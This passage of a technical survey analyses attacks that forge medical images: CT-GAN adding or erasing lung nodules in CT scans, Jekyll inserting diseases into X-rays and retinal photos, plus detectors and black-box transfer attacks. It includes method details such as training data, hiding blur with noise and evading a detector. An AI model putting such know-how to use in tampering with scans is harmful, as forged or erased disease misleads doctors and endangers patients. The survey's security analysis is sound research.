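A lung scan can contain over 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), while the best GANs of the time could handle images of about 2 million pixels. Mirsky and colleagues therefore gave their GAN only a 32×32×32-voxel cube of the scan. They blanked out the central 16×16×16 voxels, and the generator filled the hole to match the surrounding tissue, a technique called in-painting.

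The network is a three-dimensional version of the image-to-image GAN that learns from matched pairs. For in-painting, each pair is made from one real cube by blanking out the middle of a copy. The discriminator receives the blanked cube along with the filling, so it can learn to reject a filling that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as one that cuts off a blood vessel at the edge of the hole.

The generator's output depends on the cubes it learns from, so the team trained two GANs. The first trained only on cubes with a nodule of 10 to 16 mm in the middle, and learned to fill any hole with a large nodule. The second trained only on cubes with nodules smaller than 3 mm, and learned to fill the hole with nearly healthy tissue. To remove a tumour, the program blanks it out and the second GAN fills the hole.

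CT-GAN's generator never receives the tumour it erases, so it has no information from which to leave a trace. This avoids a weakness of the CycleGAN used on mammograms, whose training encourages it to leave such traces. The tumour has to fit inside the hole, though, or its edges will remain in the scan.

After the GAN fills the hole, the program scales the cube back to the proportions of the scan, adds noise to hide the blur that scaling causes, and pastes it back into place. The process is automatic and fast. With a hospital's permission, the team also showed that an intruder could intercept scans on the hospital's internal network.

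A tumour copied from another patient's scan may stand out from its surroundings, because each CT scanner produces its own noise pattern. Tumours also tend to be attached to the lung wall or an airway, and these attachments are hard to redraw by hand across many slices.

### Training on public scans

The training scans came from LIDC-IDRI, a free collection in which radiologists had marked the position and size of each nodule. Mirsky and colleagues used 888 of its scans, with 1,186 marked nodules. Only 169 of these nodules were the right size for the GAN that adds cancer, about half the number of cancer images that the Zurich team had for its mammograms. Mirsky's team partly made up for the shortage with data augmentation. They flipped, shifted and rotated each cube, which turned the 169 examples into 11,323.

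For the removal GAN, they took scans in which the radiologists had marked no nodules and used software to find tiny benign nodules. They chose 867 of these nodules and expanded them to 58,089 cubes in the same way. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on a single graphics card.

So few examples were probably enough because the GAN only had to learn what a nodule looks like and how it joins the tissue next to it, not how to generate a whole chest. Mirsky and colleagues also tried CycleGAN, but it could not add realistic cancer to their three-dimensional samples. They suggested that the anatomy was too complex for the small number of training samples, and that filling a gap is easier than translating between different bodies.

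### What the radiologists diagnosed

The team hired three radiologists to read 100 scans, 70 of them altered. In the first round, the radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any were forged. In the second, they knew about the attack and read 20 new scans, half of them altered. Unlike the Pittsburgh readers, who only judged whether a mammogram was real, these radiologists made diagnoses.

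| | Blind round | Informed round |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer added | 30 | 5 |
| Scans with cancer removed | 30 | 5 |
| Unaltered scans | 20 | 10 |
| Added cancers diagnosed as cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Patients with removed cancers diagnosed as healthy | 94% | 87% |

Each percentage combines the answers of all three radiologists. In the blind round, they were correct in only one of 90 readings of fake cancers and five of 90 readings of removed cancers. One removal failed because the program had added too much noise, which looked like a hazy type of cancer.

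The paper also gives higher figures for the informed round, 70% for added cancers and 90% for removed ones. These figures appear to include an automated screening tool as a fourth reader.

The fake cancers would have affected the patients. According to *Hospital viruses*, a Washington Post article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, the radiologists recommended follow-up treatment and a specialist for every patient in whom they saw cancerous nodules, and an immediate biopsy or other surgery for at least a third of them. Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher quoted in the article, said that doctors take several more steps before they operate or prescribe chemotherapy. A false diagnosis would still cause distress and could affect a patient's insurance. Removing a cancer from a scan is more dangerous in that the patient may get no further tests.

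Mirsky and colleagues could also control the size of the nodule their GAN generated. An attacker could use this to make a fake tumour appear to grow from one scan to the next, which doctors treat as a strong sign of cancer. The team left this feature out of the version the radiologists saw.

### How much a study with three readers can show

The blind result shows that forgeries made from public data can mislead experienced radiologists who have no reason to suspect them. Three radiologists are too few to represent the profession, and their readings of the same scan are not independent, but the result is so one-sided that these limitations hardly affect the conclusion. Even if a larger study found a rate of 85% instead of 99%, the attack would still be serious.

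The informed round is much weaker evidence because it used only five scans of each kind. The 60% rate for added cancers represents 9 of 15 readings, and the 87% rate for removed cancers represents 13 of 15. Even if the readings were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 32% to 84% and from 60% to 98%. One unusually good or bad forgery could also shift a rate by 20 percentage points.

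The radiologists seemed to benefit more from the warning when cancer had been added than when it had been removed, plausibly because they can examine a fake nodule, while a successful removal leaves nothing to attract their attention. But the difference amounts to four readings, so it may be chance.

*Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* describes a larger study of a related skill, in which ten radiologists judged whether 300 CT images were real or made by a GAN. Half were GAN-made. The radiologists' overall accuracy was 59.4%, and they recognised only 51.9% of the fakes, which is close to guessing. Experience made no significant difference. However, these fakes were entirely synthetic, and the radiologists did not make diagnoses. The study supports the view that radiologists can't reliably spot GAN-made CT images, but it doesn't replicate CT-GAN's misdiagnosis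 rates.

### The automated screening tool

Mirsky and colleagues also ran the altered scans through a lung cancer screening model that they considered state of the art. They wrote that it misdiagnosed every altered patient, but their detailed results show a slightly lower success rate. The model accepted all the fake cancers, but it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 blind-round scans from which they had removed it, so it missed 87% of the removed cancers.

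Training the two GANs required neither the target model's parameters nor its outputs. The result is therefore better evidence that an attack with public data can work than the Pittsburgh study, in which the GAN's discriminator started out as a copy of the target model.

In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on a different diagnostic tool and at a much larger scale. They made 8,577 altered scans, again from LIDC-IDRI, with three generators: CT-GAN's own network, a three-dimensional CycleGAN and a diffusion model. Before the changes, the tool usually gave malignant nodules higher scores than benign ones. Afterwards, it usually gave higher scores to the nodules that had originally been benign.

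The CycleGAN in this study also filled in holes, translating between blanked cubes and complete ones, whereas Mirsky and colleagues had described theirs as translating directly between benign and malignant images. This suggests in-painting matters more to the attack than the type of generator, although Zingarini and colleagues did not test that directly.

Their test was easier for the attacker in one respect. The diagnostic tool normally searches the scan for nodules and then classifies each one it finds, but Zingarini and colleagues ran only the classification stage, at the exact spot they had altered. The results therefore don't show how often the tool would have found the fake nodules on its own. The study also had no human readers.

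### The advantages and limits of a local change

CT-GAN leaves every voxel outside the cube as the scanner recorded it. The patient's ribs, heart and blood vessels are genuine, so comparing them with an older scan would not reveal the tampering. The mammogram CycleGAN, by contrast, could alter the whole breast.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework* that each edit changes between 1/1024 and 1/256 of the pixels in a slice. Even four edits affect only about 1% of the slice. The scan keeps its full resolution, unlike the forged mammograms.

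A person or program has to choose where CT-GAN puts the nodule, because it fills any hole it receives, even where no tumour would grow. A whole-image GAN such as the Zurich team's learns placement along with the rest of the image. Mirsky and colleagues offered two ways to choose the location. One was to pick a random point near the middle of the left or right lung, which they said succeeded in 99.1% of the 888 scans. The other was to use software to find a tiny existing nodule, then replace it with a large one.

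Later users of the method had more trouble with placement than the 99.1% suggests. Reichman, Jing and colleagues, in *Medical Image Tampering Detection*, used CT-GAN to add nodules to 891 scans and remove them from 758. They guided the random placement with statistics from real nodules, which lie more often near the edge of the lung. They still had to discard scans in which the process repeatedly produced unrealistic results, and they did not have radiologists check the rest. Discarding failures is reasonable when building a dataset, but an attacker with one victim can't switch to an easier scan.

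Zingarini and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by enlarging existing small nodules, and they put new ones near benign nodules. When they "removed" a cancer, they usually shrank it to less than 8 mm instead of erasing it, so a radiologist would still see a nodule, but one that looked harmless.

CT-GAN also limits the kinds of disease an attacker can forge. A nodule fits inside a small cube, as do many other compact abnormalities. Mirsky and colleagues also produced examples of brain tumours in MRI scans. *Generation of synthetic ground glass nodules using generative adversarial networks (GANs)* extends the approach to hazy nodules, which have less distinct edges, by using the whole lung as context. But emphysema can damage tissue throughout both lungs, and an enlarged heart changes the outline of surrounding structures. To forge these, an attacker would have to translate the whole image,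 changing much of it while keeping the patient recognisable.

### When the nodule is not what the model relies on

A local change can also fail because the target model's output depends on something else. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of this, though it is an audit rather than an attack. Sybil predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single CT scan. The team used a diffusion model to remove and insert nodules in scans, and measured how Sybil's prediction changed.

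To erase a nodule, the researchers blanked it out and had the diffusion model fill the gap. Two radiologists then examined 40 small cubes of lung, half of them with filled gaps, and correctly judged whether a cube had been altered 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The test was limited because only two radiologists took part and they didn't see the rest of the scan.

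The team erased every possible combination of a patient's nodules and found that a simple formula reproduced Sybil's score $f$ closely:

$$f \approx \mu + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}n_i n_j$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is present and 0 if the team has erased it. Each nodule adds $\phi_i$ to the score, $\phi_{ij}$ is an adjustment for each pair of nodules, and $\mu$ is the score of the same scan without any nodules. In most cases the formula worked almost perfectly even without the adjustment for pairs.

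Under the formula, an attacker who erases every nodule lowers the score to $\mu$ but no further. In one of the two collections that Sobieski and colleagues studied, many patients with confirmed cancer had a $\mu$ close to their original score, because Sybil's score depended mostly on the rest of the scan. Removing the cancer from such a scan might fool a radiologist but barely change Sybil's prediction. In the other collection, which had more severe cases, the score depended more on the nodules, so removing them should have had more effect.

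Adding a nodule has similarly uneven results. Sobieski and colleagues inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 places in one patient's lungs. It sharply raised Sybil's score at the base of the lung but had less effect near the lung's outer lining, and at another spot Sybil failed to detect it. Tests on 12 patients with 20 different nodules confirmed that malignant nodules generally raised the score less near the edge of the lung. This is worrying even without an attacker, because the most common type of lung cancer usually starts there. It also means that an attacker who can't query the model may choose a place where the nodule convinces a radiologist but has little effect on the model's score.

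The audit also found a real counterpart to the marker from the portable X-ray machine. In one patient without cancer, half of the risk Sybil predicted came from two heart-monitor electrodes stuck to the chest. Drawing electrodes on a scan might therefore raise Sybil's score without misleading a radiologist, although Sobieski and colleagues only tested removing them.

These results concern only one target model, Sybil, and the diffusion model was trained on data from the same lung screening trial. They still make it harder to generalise from the near-perfect success rates of 2019. How well a forged nodule fools the target model depends on how much that model uses nodules, which can vary from patient to patient.

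### Later generators

Sobieski and colleagues also found a way to make a copied tumour fit its new surroundings. They pasted in a real nodule from another patient, partly covered it with noise, and had the diffusion model remove the noise. Too little noise left the join visible, while too much made the nodule lose its original character. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules to find the best amount of noise. An attacker could use this method to add a copy of a particular real tumour to a patient's scan, which CT-GAN cannot do.

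*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that general image editors controlled by written instructions can now also convincingly add lesions to real medical scans or remove them, and its collection of forgeries covers 19 kinds of disease. An attacker with such an editor may no longer need to collect scans and train a GAN. Researchers have responded with detectors and with protective patterns, such as those from *MITS-GAN* (2024), which are designed to disrupt CT-GAN. However, *HexMIL* (2026) reports that current medical detectors still struggle with forgeries from generators they were not trained on.

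## Jekyll: adding a disease while keeping the patient recognisable

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) built an attack for diseases too extensive to add by filling a small hole in a scan. Their generator redraws the whole picture in one pass, so it has to learn both to draw the disease and to keep the patient recognisable. They tested it on chest X-rays, adding cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and on photographs of the retina, adding diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes).

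### What the attacker has

The attacker breaks into a hospital's image archive, or already has access as an employee, and replaces a patient's picture before anyone reads it. A dishonest clinic could do the same to bill an insurer for unnecessary treatment. The attacker has only that one picture of the victim, sends no queries, and doesn't know whether a doctor, a program or both will read the replacement.

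Everything else comes from public collections. Each public image needs a disease label and an anonymous patient number, but nobody has to mark where the disease is. CT-GAN, which fills holes in lung scans, needed the position and size of each nodule.

An attacker could substitute a sick stranger's X-ray, but the hospital might compare it with the patient's earlier images. Doctors may not be very good at this, because one person's chest X-rays vary so much between visits that people find them hard to match (Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan, 2023, *X-ray Recognition*). Software does far better. The network in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) judged whether two X-rays showed the same person with 95.55% accuracy, on the public collection that Mangaokar and colleagues used. Keeping the patient recognisable probably matters most where a hospital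 checks identity automatically.

### The four terms of the training objective

Jekyll builds on CycleGAN, which has two generators. Here, $G$ adds the disease to a healthy image $x$, and $F$ removes it from a diseased image $y$.

The **adversarial term** makes the forgeries look like real images of the disease. It uses squared errors instead of logarithms. In the standard form, the discriminator $D_Y$ minimises

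$$\mathbb{E}_y[(D_Y(y)-1)^2]+\mathbb{E}_x[D_Y(G(x))^2]$$

while $G$ minimises $\mathbb{E}_x[(D_Y(G(x))-1)^2]$. The discriminator thus learns to score real images near 1 and forgeries near 0, and the generator tries to move the forgeries' scores to 1. A forgery with a score of 0 costs the generator 1, and one with a score of 0.5 costs it 0.25, so the generator still gets a strong signal when the discriminator firmly rejects its work. (The paper combines both goals in one expression for the discriminators to maximise. That expression has no maximum, so the code presumably uses the standard form.) The discriminator scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels rather than the image as a whole.

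Mangaokar and colleagues found that this term often wasn't enough. A slightly larger heart is a subtle change, and a generator can satisfy the discriminator by nearly copying its healthy input. They therefore added a **disease term**, which uses a separate classifier $S$ that the attacker trains on public images:

$$L_{\text{disease}}=\mathbb{E}_x[-\log S(G(x))]$$

Here $S(G(x))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen disease. The resulting loss for the generator is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

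The generator learns from the gradients of $S$, which makes $S$ a kind of stand-in model. Those gradients can lead the generator to draw a visibly larger heart, but they could also lead it to add a faint pattern that raises the score without showing any disease. Jekyll is meant to work purely by inserting features, so its experiments have to rule out such a pattern.

The **cycle term**, $L_{\text{cycle}}$, is CycleGAN's penalty for a round trip through both generators that doesn't restore the original image. It treats every pixel alike, whether or not the pixel helps to distinguish one patient from another. The **identity term** addresses this:

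$$L_{\text{identity}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\phi(x)-\phi(G(x))\|_1+\|\phi(F(G(x)))-\phi(G(x))\|_1\big]$$

The function $\phi$ gives the activations in an inner layer of a network trained to identify patients from their images. The network's final output would be useless because the victim isn't one of the patients it can identify, but features that distinguish other people, such as the shape of the ribs, should also distinguish the victim. The term keeps these features similar in the original, the forgery and the reconstruction.

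The full objective is a weighted sum:

$$L=\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{disease}}L_{\text{disease}}+\lambda_{\text{identity}}L_{\text{identity}}+\lambda_{\text{cycle}}L_{\text{cycle}}$$

For cardiomegaly, the weights were 20, 50, 25 and 200, in that order. For the most advanced stage of retinopathy, they were 5, 10, 20 and 200. The team found these weights by trial on a validation set. The weights don't show how important each term is, because the terms have different scales. Training one version took about 17 hours on a single graphics card. The forgeries measured 256 by 256 pixels.

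### What fails without each term

The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, published by the US National Institutes of Health. Mangaokar and colleagues used the images of 24,000 patients to build the attack and the rest to test it. They also split a public set of retinal photographs from 88,702 people, using half to build the attack and half to test it. The attacker's share included 1,349 images of cardiomegaly, 4,977 of effusion and 982 of advanced ("proliferative") retinopathy, along with more than 32,000 images without disease for each attack.

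The team then trained new classifiers on the test patients, one to detect the disease and another to identify the patient. The disease rate is the share of altered images that the first classifier labelled with the chosen disease, and the identity rate is the share that the second matched to the right patient. The team attacked 6,235 healthy images for cardiomegaly, 6,883 for effusion and 703 for advanced retinopathy, all of which both classifiers had classified correctly before they were altered.

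| Version (disease rate / identity rate) | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Advanced retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Jekyll | 82.8% / 95.2% | 95.7% / 94.4% | 100% / 88.4% |
| No disease term | 49.4% / 94.6% | 55.2% / 97.1% | 89.3% / 93.8% |
| No identity term | 75.7% / 86.7% | 97.5% / 91.4% | 99.8% / 82.2% |
| Neither term | 45.2% / 94.2% | 44.2% / 96.9% | 96.7% / 85.0% |
| StarGAN | 74.6% / 79.8% | 70.0% / 90.8% | 87.9% / 93.1% |
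| IPCGAN | 36.1% / 99.3% | 64.3% / 99.3% | 2.4% / 98.5% |
| Pix2Pix | 62.2% / 0.3% | 97.6% / 0.08% | 100% / 0.1% |

On X-rays, the disease term made the largest difference. Without it, the generator inserted the disease only about half the time. The identity term changed the identity rate by only 3 to 8.5 percentage points, but without it the images also became noisy and blurred. With neither term, Jekyll is an ordinary CycleGAN, which Mangaokar and colleagues conclude isn't good enough for the attack. That is true for X-rays, but on retinal photographs an ordinary CycleGAN already succeeded 96.7% of the time, and the two terms together added only about three percentage points to each rate.

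The last three rows list other GANs that the team adapted or used as a baseline. StarGAN uses a single generator for all directions of change. IPCGAN was designed to make faces look older, and has an identity term but no cycle term. Pix2Pix normally learns from matched pairs, but the team trained it on random pairs of healthy and sick patients. Its images showed the disease but almost never the right patient. IPCGAN's images preserved the patient's identity but often lacked the disease.

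*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off in newer image editors, where copying the original preserves the whole image but fails to make the requested edit. It also points out that an edit can add the requested finding but alter another, or move a medical device. Jekyll's two rates would not reveal such a mistake.

The team never tested Jekyll without the adversarial term or the cycle term, so the importance of these terms is supported by argument, not experiment. IPCGAN kept patients recognisable without a cycle term, which suggests that a strong identity term can sometimes replace it. The Pix2Pix comparison doesn't show whether the terms are needed either, because training on random pairs taught Pix2Pix to imitate other people's images.

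### What the success rates measure

On real images, the disease classifiers used in the test were 80% accurate for cardiomegaly, 80.7% for effusion and 87.1% for advanced retinopathy. If the cardiomegaly classifier was equally accurate on images with and without the disease, it would flag about 80% of real cases, which is close to the 82.8% of forgeries it flagged.

The rates for effusion and retinopathy are higher than one would expect for real cases. The generator may have exaggerated the disease, but faint patterns learned from $S$ may also have transferred to the test classifier. Both classifiers were DenseNet-121 models trained in the same way on different patients from one collection, which favours transfer. Testing the forgeries on a classifier with a different design would have helped separate the two explanations.

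Some evidence suggests that the attack visibly changed the X-rays. Sample images show larger hearts and fluid outside the lungs. When the team used another research tool to map the regions that most strongly indicated cardiomegaly, it highlighted the heart in both real and forged images. Among the failures, some hearts had grown too little to change the label, and some original images had no distinct heart outline to enlarge.

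The retinal evidence is weaker. Jekyll added pale spots resembling cotton wool, which occur in diabetic retinopathy, but the defining sign of the proliferative stage is the growth of new blood vessels. No eye specialist checked the forgeries because the team had trouble recruiting any.

The identity rates also need caution, because the test network had the same design as the network behind the identity term and only had to choose the best match from a fixed list of patients. For X-rays, the list consisted of people with at least ten images each. For retinas, there were only two photographs per person, one of each eye, so the team made blurred and rotated copies for both training and testing. The 88.4% therefore shows that a forgery still resembles the photograph it came from, but not that it would match a photograph from another visit.

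The team also extracted the blood vessel patterns from the retinal images before and after the attack and compared them. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, images given advanced retinopathy scored 0.71 and those given the preceding stage scored 0.89. Some loss of similarity is realistic because the disease itself damages the vessels. Mangaokar and colleagues suspect that the fluid added to X-rays sometimes hid the ribs and other structures needed to recognise the patient.

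The attacker's and victims' images also came from the same collections. Jekyll works without queries or access to the target model, but its data matched the target's unusually well. A hospital with different machines and patients would be a harder test.

### Making the disease progress

A forged disease should normally get worse, or at least change, between visits. One of the two methods Mangaokar and colleagues proposed for this is to train a version of Jekyll for each stage, which requires public images labelled by stage. For severe retinopathy, the stage before the proliferative one, the disease rate was 99.6% and the identity rate 97.5%.

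If only late-stage images are available, the attacker can blend the healthy image $I_{nd}$ with its forged version $I_d$:

$$I_f=\alpha I_d+(1-\alpha)I_{nd}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the disease has advanced. The team made three intermediate stages of cardiomegaly, with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The test classifier gave the disease a steadily higher probability as $\alpha$ rose, and a doctor who looked at several examples found them plausible. This is somewhat surprising, because blending gradually brightens the strip of lung that the enlarged heart would cover, rather than moving the edge of the heart. Blending works only because Jekyll keeps the rest of the forged image aligned with the original.

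Neither experiment simulated a follow-up visit. The team made every stage from the same original image, but at a real follow-up the attacker would have a new image with the patient in a slightly different position. Jekyll receives only that new image, so nothing in the method makes the second forgery consistent with the first. Natural variation between visits might hide some of the inconsistencies.

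### The study with physicians

Three resident physicians in internal or general medicine, each from a different hospital, took part in the study. They had experience with chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each looked at 150 images, a third of them healthy, a third with real cardiomegaly and a third with cardiomegaly added by Jekyll. They judged whether the disease was present and did not know that any images were forged.

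At least two of the three physicians saw cardiomegaly in 80% of the forgeries, compared with 88% of the real cases. All three saw it in 60% of each group. At least two saw it in only about three of the 50 healthy images, so the forgeries contained something that physicians took for the disease. This is the best evidence that, at least for cardiomegaly, Jekyll does more than exploit weaknesses of classifiers.

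Mangaokar and colleagues found no significant difference between the results for real and forged disease (p = 0.41), but each group had only 50 images. A 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 6 points in favour of the forgeries to 22 points against them, so physicians might still find the forged disease noticeably less convincing.

In the second part, the physicians looked at 100 diseased images and tried to tell which were computer-generated. Half were, but the physicians did not know this. Their accuracy was 48%, 48% and 55%, no better than guessing, and they hardly agreed on which images looked fake.

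The selection of images made both parts easier for the attacker. The team used only forgeries and real cases of disease to which the test classifier gave a disease probability above 0.8. Jekyll also blurred the small text markings often found in a corner of X-rays. The team sharpened these automatically by blending in the original markings, so that the physicians would concentrate on the anatomy. An attacker could do the same, but the study doesn't show how many physicians would have noticed the blur.

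Another limitation is that Jekyll's images are small, with about 1% as many pixels as a 2,000 by 3,000 chest X-ray. Mirsky and colleagues, who created CT-GAN, had argued that very low-resolution forgeries of whole scans would raise suspicion if they replaced the originals. Mangaokar and colleagues suggested ways to produce larger images but didn't test them.

Specialists may also do better than the three residents. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 17 radiologists distinguished chest X-rays generated by RoentGen from real ones with 62% to 78% accuracy. But synthetic X-rays often have giveaways, such as overly symmetrical lungs, that an altered image of a real patient may lack.

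### Two ways to detect the forgeries

Mangaokar and colleagues tried two detectors, only one of which had been trained on forgeries. The other looks for unusual relationships between colours, since GANs don't explicitly learn to reproduce those found in real images. It learned what is normal from 232 real retinal photographs and flagged anything too different. It can't be used on grey-scale X-rays.

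Its accuracy was 60.1% on about 700 real and 700 forged photographs. It apparently caught only 29% of the forgeries, and 77% of the images it flagged were forged. The paper prints these two percentages the other way round, but only this order is consistent with the overall accuracy.

The second detector was MesoNet, a small network designed to spot faked videos of faces. After training on real and forged images, it was 99.4% accurate on cardiomegaly and 98.1% accurate on advanced retinopathy when tested on images of new patients. But the forgeries used for training and testing came from the same version of Jekyll.

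The team then modified Jekyll and retrained it without access to the detector. MesoNet's accuracy fell to 56.8% on cardiomegaly, where it caught only 6% of the new forgeries, and to 83.4% on retinopathy, where it caught 70%. The paper doesn't report how well the modified version inserted the diseases or preserved identity, so it may have done either less well than the original. The team also didn't retrain MesoNet on the new forgeries, as a defender with some examples would.

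More recent detectors seem to be better at detecting unfamiliar forgeries. Chen and colleagues tested a detector on altered chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain scans. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 93.9% when they left images made by four of the image-editing tools out of the training data. However, nobody had modified those tools to avoid detection, so this test was easier than the one MesoNet failed.

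### Whole-image changes compared with local ones

Mangaokar and colleagues present Jekyll as easier to use than CT-GAN and suitable for more diseases. They did not run the two attacks on the same images, so most of the comparison is based on how the methods work.

The Jekyll paper describes CT-GAN as needing at least 14 complex steps, including manual touch-ups, while Jekyll needs a single pass through the generator. Mirsky and colleagues, who created CT-GAN, do list 14 steps, but a program carries out all of them. The list also includes obtaining the scan and putting it back, which Jekyll's attacker must do as well. Jekyll's attacker must also first train a disease classifier and an identity network, and sharpening the text markings was an extra step. Jekyll's clearest practical advantages are that it needs no marked disease locations for training and that the attacker doesn't have to choose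 a location. Mirsky and colleagues found that a random location was usually good enough for CT-GAN, although later users had more difficulty.

The experiments show that Jekyll can add diseases that affect large or scattered areas, but the claim that a local method could not do so rests on argument alone. Jekyll is not the only method to succeed with two types of image, because Mirsky and colleagues also used theirs to add brain tumours to MRI scans.

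CT-GAN fills in a cube within a three-dimensional scan, but the Jekyll paper wrongly says that it alters one flat slice. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that Jekyll could be extended to such scans by translating a middle slice, but they didn't try it. A disease that appeared in one slice but not in the slices next to it would probably look wrong to a radiologist.

The comparison also leaves out an advantage of local changes. CT-GAN changes only part of the scan, so it keeps the patient recognisable without any identity term. Jekyll has to learn to do this, and sometimes fails. Newer methods that edit with diffusion models have the same difficulty. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) report in *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis* that these methods often distort parts of a chest X-ray that should stay the same.

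In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited chest X-rays still reflected the patient's age. They used software to estimate age from the images and compared the estimates with the recorded ages. The correlation was 0.89 for real images but only 0.48 and 0.64 for two earlier diffusion editors. Their own editor reached 0.82 when it could change the whole image and 0.83 when they confined it to the region where the disease normally appears. A disease classifier did almost equally well on both sets of edited images, which included cases of an enlarged heart and fluid in or around the lungs. These results suggest that a local method can handle even these conditions if the region is large enough, and that a whole-image method can keep most of the patient's characteristics.

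## Small perturbations made with stand-in models and public images

An attacker who only has to fool software can use a small perturbation that leaves the anatomy in the image unchanged. An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can compute the gradient on another network, the stand-in model, and rely on the perturbation transferring to the target.

Percentages from these experiments are hard to compare because the studies differed in what access the attacker had, how much the pixel values could change and what counted as success. Most used standard research datasets instead of medical images. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

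### Copying a model through its answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, attacked a digit classifier run by MetaMind, an online service. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a model and revealed only its accuracy, 94.97%. They then used only the label the model returned for each image they submitted.

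They first tried to train a stand-in on random noise labelled by the target, but it learned nothing useful, probably because noise doesn't resemble digits. The method that worked began with a few real digits:

1. Collect a small set of suitable images. The team used 150 MNIST digits that the target had not trained on or, in a second test, 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
2. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
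3. Train the stand-in on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the stand-in's score for the recorded label. Add the new images to the set and return to step 2.

The new images show how the target's output changes in the directions to which the stand-in is most sensitive. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

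The team then applied the gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues to the stand-in. Each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 grey levels out of 255. MetaMind's model mislabelled 84.24% of 10,000 altered digits, and 78.72% when the stand-in had started from the hand-drawn digits. These figures count every wrong label, including those for the roughly 5% of digits that the model misread even without alteration. Papernot and colleagues considered the altered digits still readable, although a change of 76 grey levels is easily noticeable.

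With the same limit and only 800 queries, the attack reached misclassification rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. The stand-in was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the pixels. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which made it an unusually easy target.

### Why the examples transfer

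A linear classifier shows how transfer can work. Suppose the attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, following the signs of the stand-in's weights. If the target's weights all have size $m$, and the two models' signs agree on a share $p$ of the pixels, the target's score moves by

$$\epsilon m n\,(2p-1)$$

With full agreement, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, as in a white-box attack. With 50% agreement it is zero, the same as the average for random noise. With 60% agreement, it is a fifth of the white-box shift. In the earlier example of an X-ray with 50,176 pixels, changing each pixel by one grey level would then shift the score by 0.4 instead of almost 2. The attacker could make up the difference by changing each pixel by five levels, which is probably one reason why transfer attacks often use limits that allow larger changes.

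Papernot and colleagues looked for this agreement in real networks by computing gradient signs on the 10,000 test digits, both for a stand-in and for a target they had trained themselves. Two random sets of signs would agree about half the time at every pixel. The two networks' signs agreed more often than that in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and the agreement grew as the stand-in's training progressed. Stand-ins whose examples transferred less well also had fewer pixels where the signs often agreed.

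The stand-in doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its gradients point in roughly the right direction. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a stand-in with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as those from stand-ins with 71.42%. The type of network mattered more. On digits, with perturbations limited to 0.4, stand-ins with convolutional layers fooled a convolutional target 61% to 76% of the time, while those without them fooled it only 43% to 54% of the time.

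Attacks transferred from a stand-in can also defeat a defence that only hides the gradient. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network so that its output hardly changes near the training images, which leaves an attacker who has the parameters with little gradient to follow. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradient-sign attack failed against such a network when they used the network's own gradient but succeeded when they used the gradient of an ordinary stand-in.

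### A GAN that draws the training images

*DaST*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues, trains the stand-in without any real images. The generator $G$ of its GAN makes training images rather than the attack itself. The target $T$ labels these images, and the stand-in $S$ learns to give the same answers.

For a generated image $\hat{x}$, let $d$ be the difference between the outputs $T(\hat{x})$ and $S(\hat{x})$. The stand-in's training lowers $d$, while the generator's training lowers

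$$L_G=e^{-d}+0.2\,L_{\text{label}}$$

The first term is 1 when the two models agree and approaches 0 as they diverge, so the generator learns to produce images that expose the stand-in's mistakes. This term alone could lead the generator to produce only a narrow range of images. The generator therefore has a separate branch for each label, and $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises a branch whose images aren't classified under its label. This penalty uses the stand-in's outputs because the target's gradient is unavailable.

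In this work's best-known result, a model on Microsoft Azure misclassified 98.35% of the altered images. The model was the MNIST example from an Azure tutorial, with an accuracy of 91.93%. The attacker saw only the labels it predicted, any wrong answer counted, and the test used only digits the model had classified correctly before they were altered. When the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong digit, the success rate was 71.15%. The average change was equivalent in size to shifting every pixel by about 43 grey levels.

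Surprisingly, a stand-in trained on MNIST's own training set did worse, at 66.25%. The tutorial model was quite simple, so a stand-in that classified digits more accurately may have imitated it less closely.

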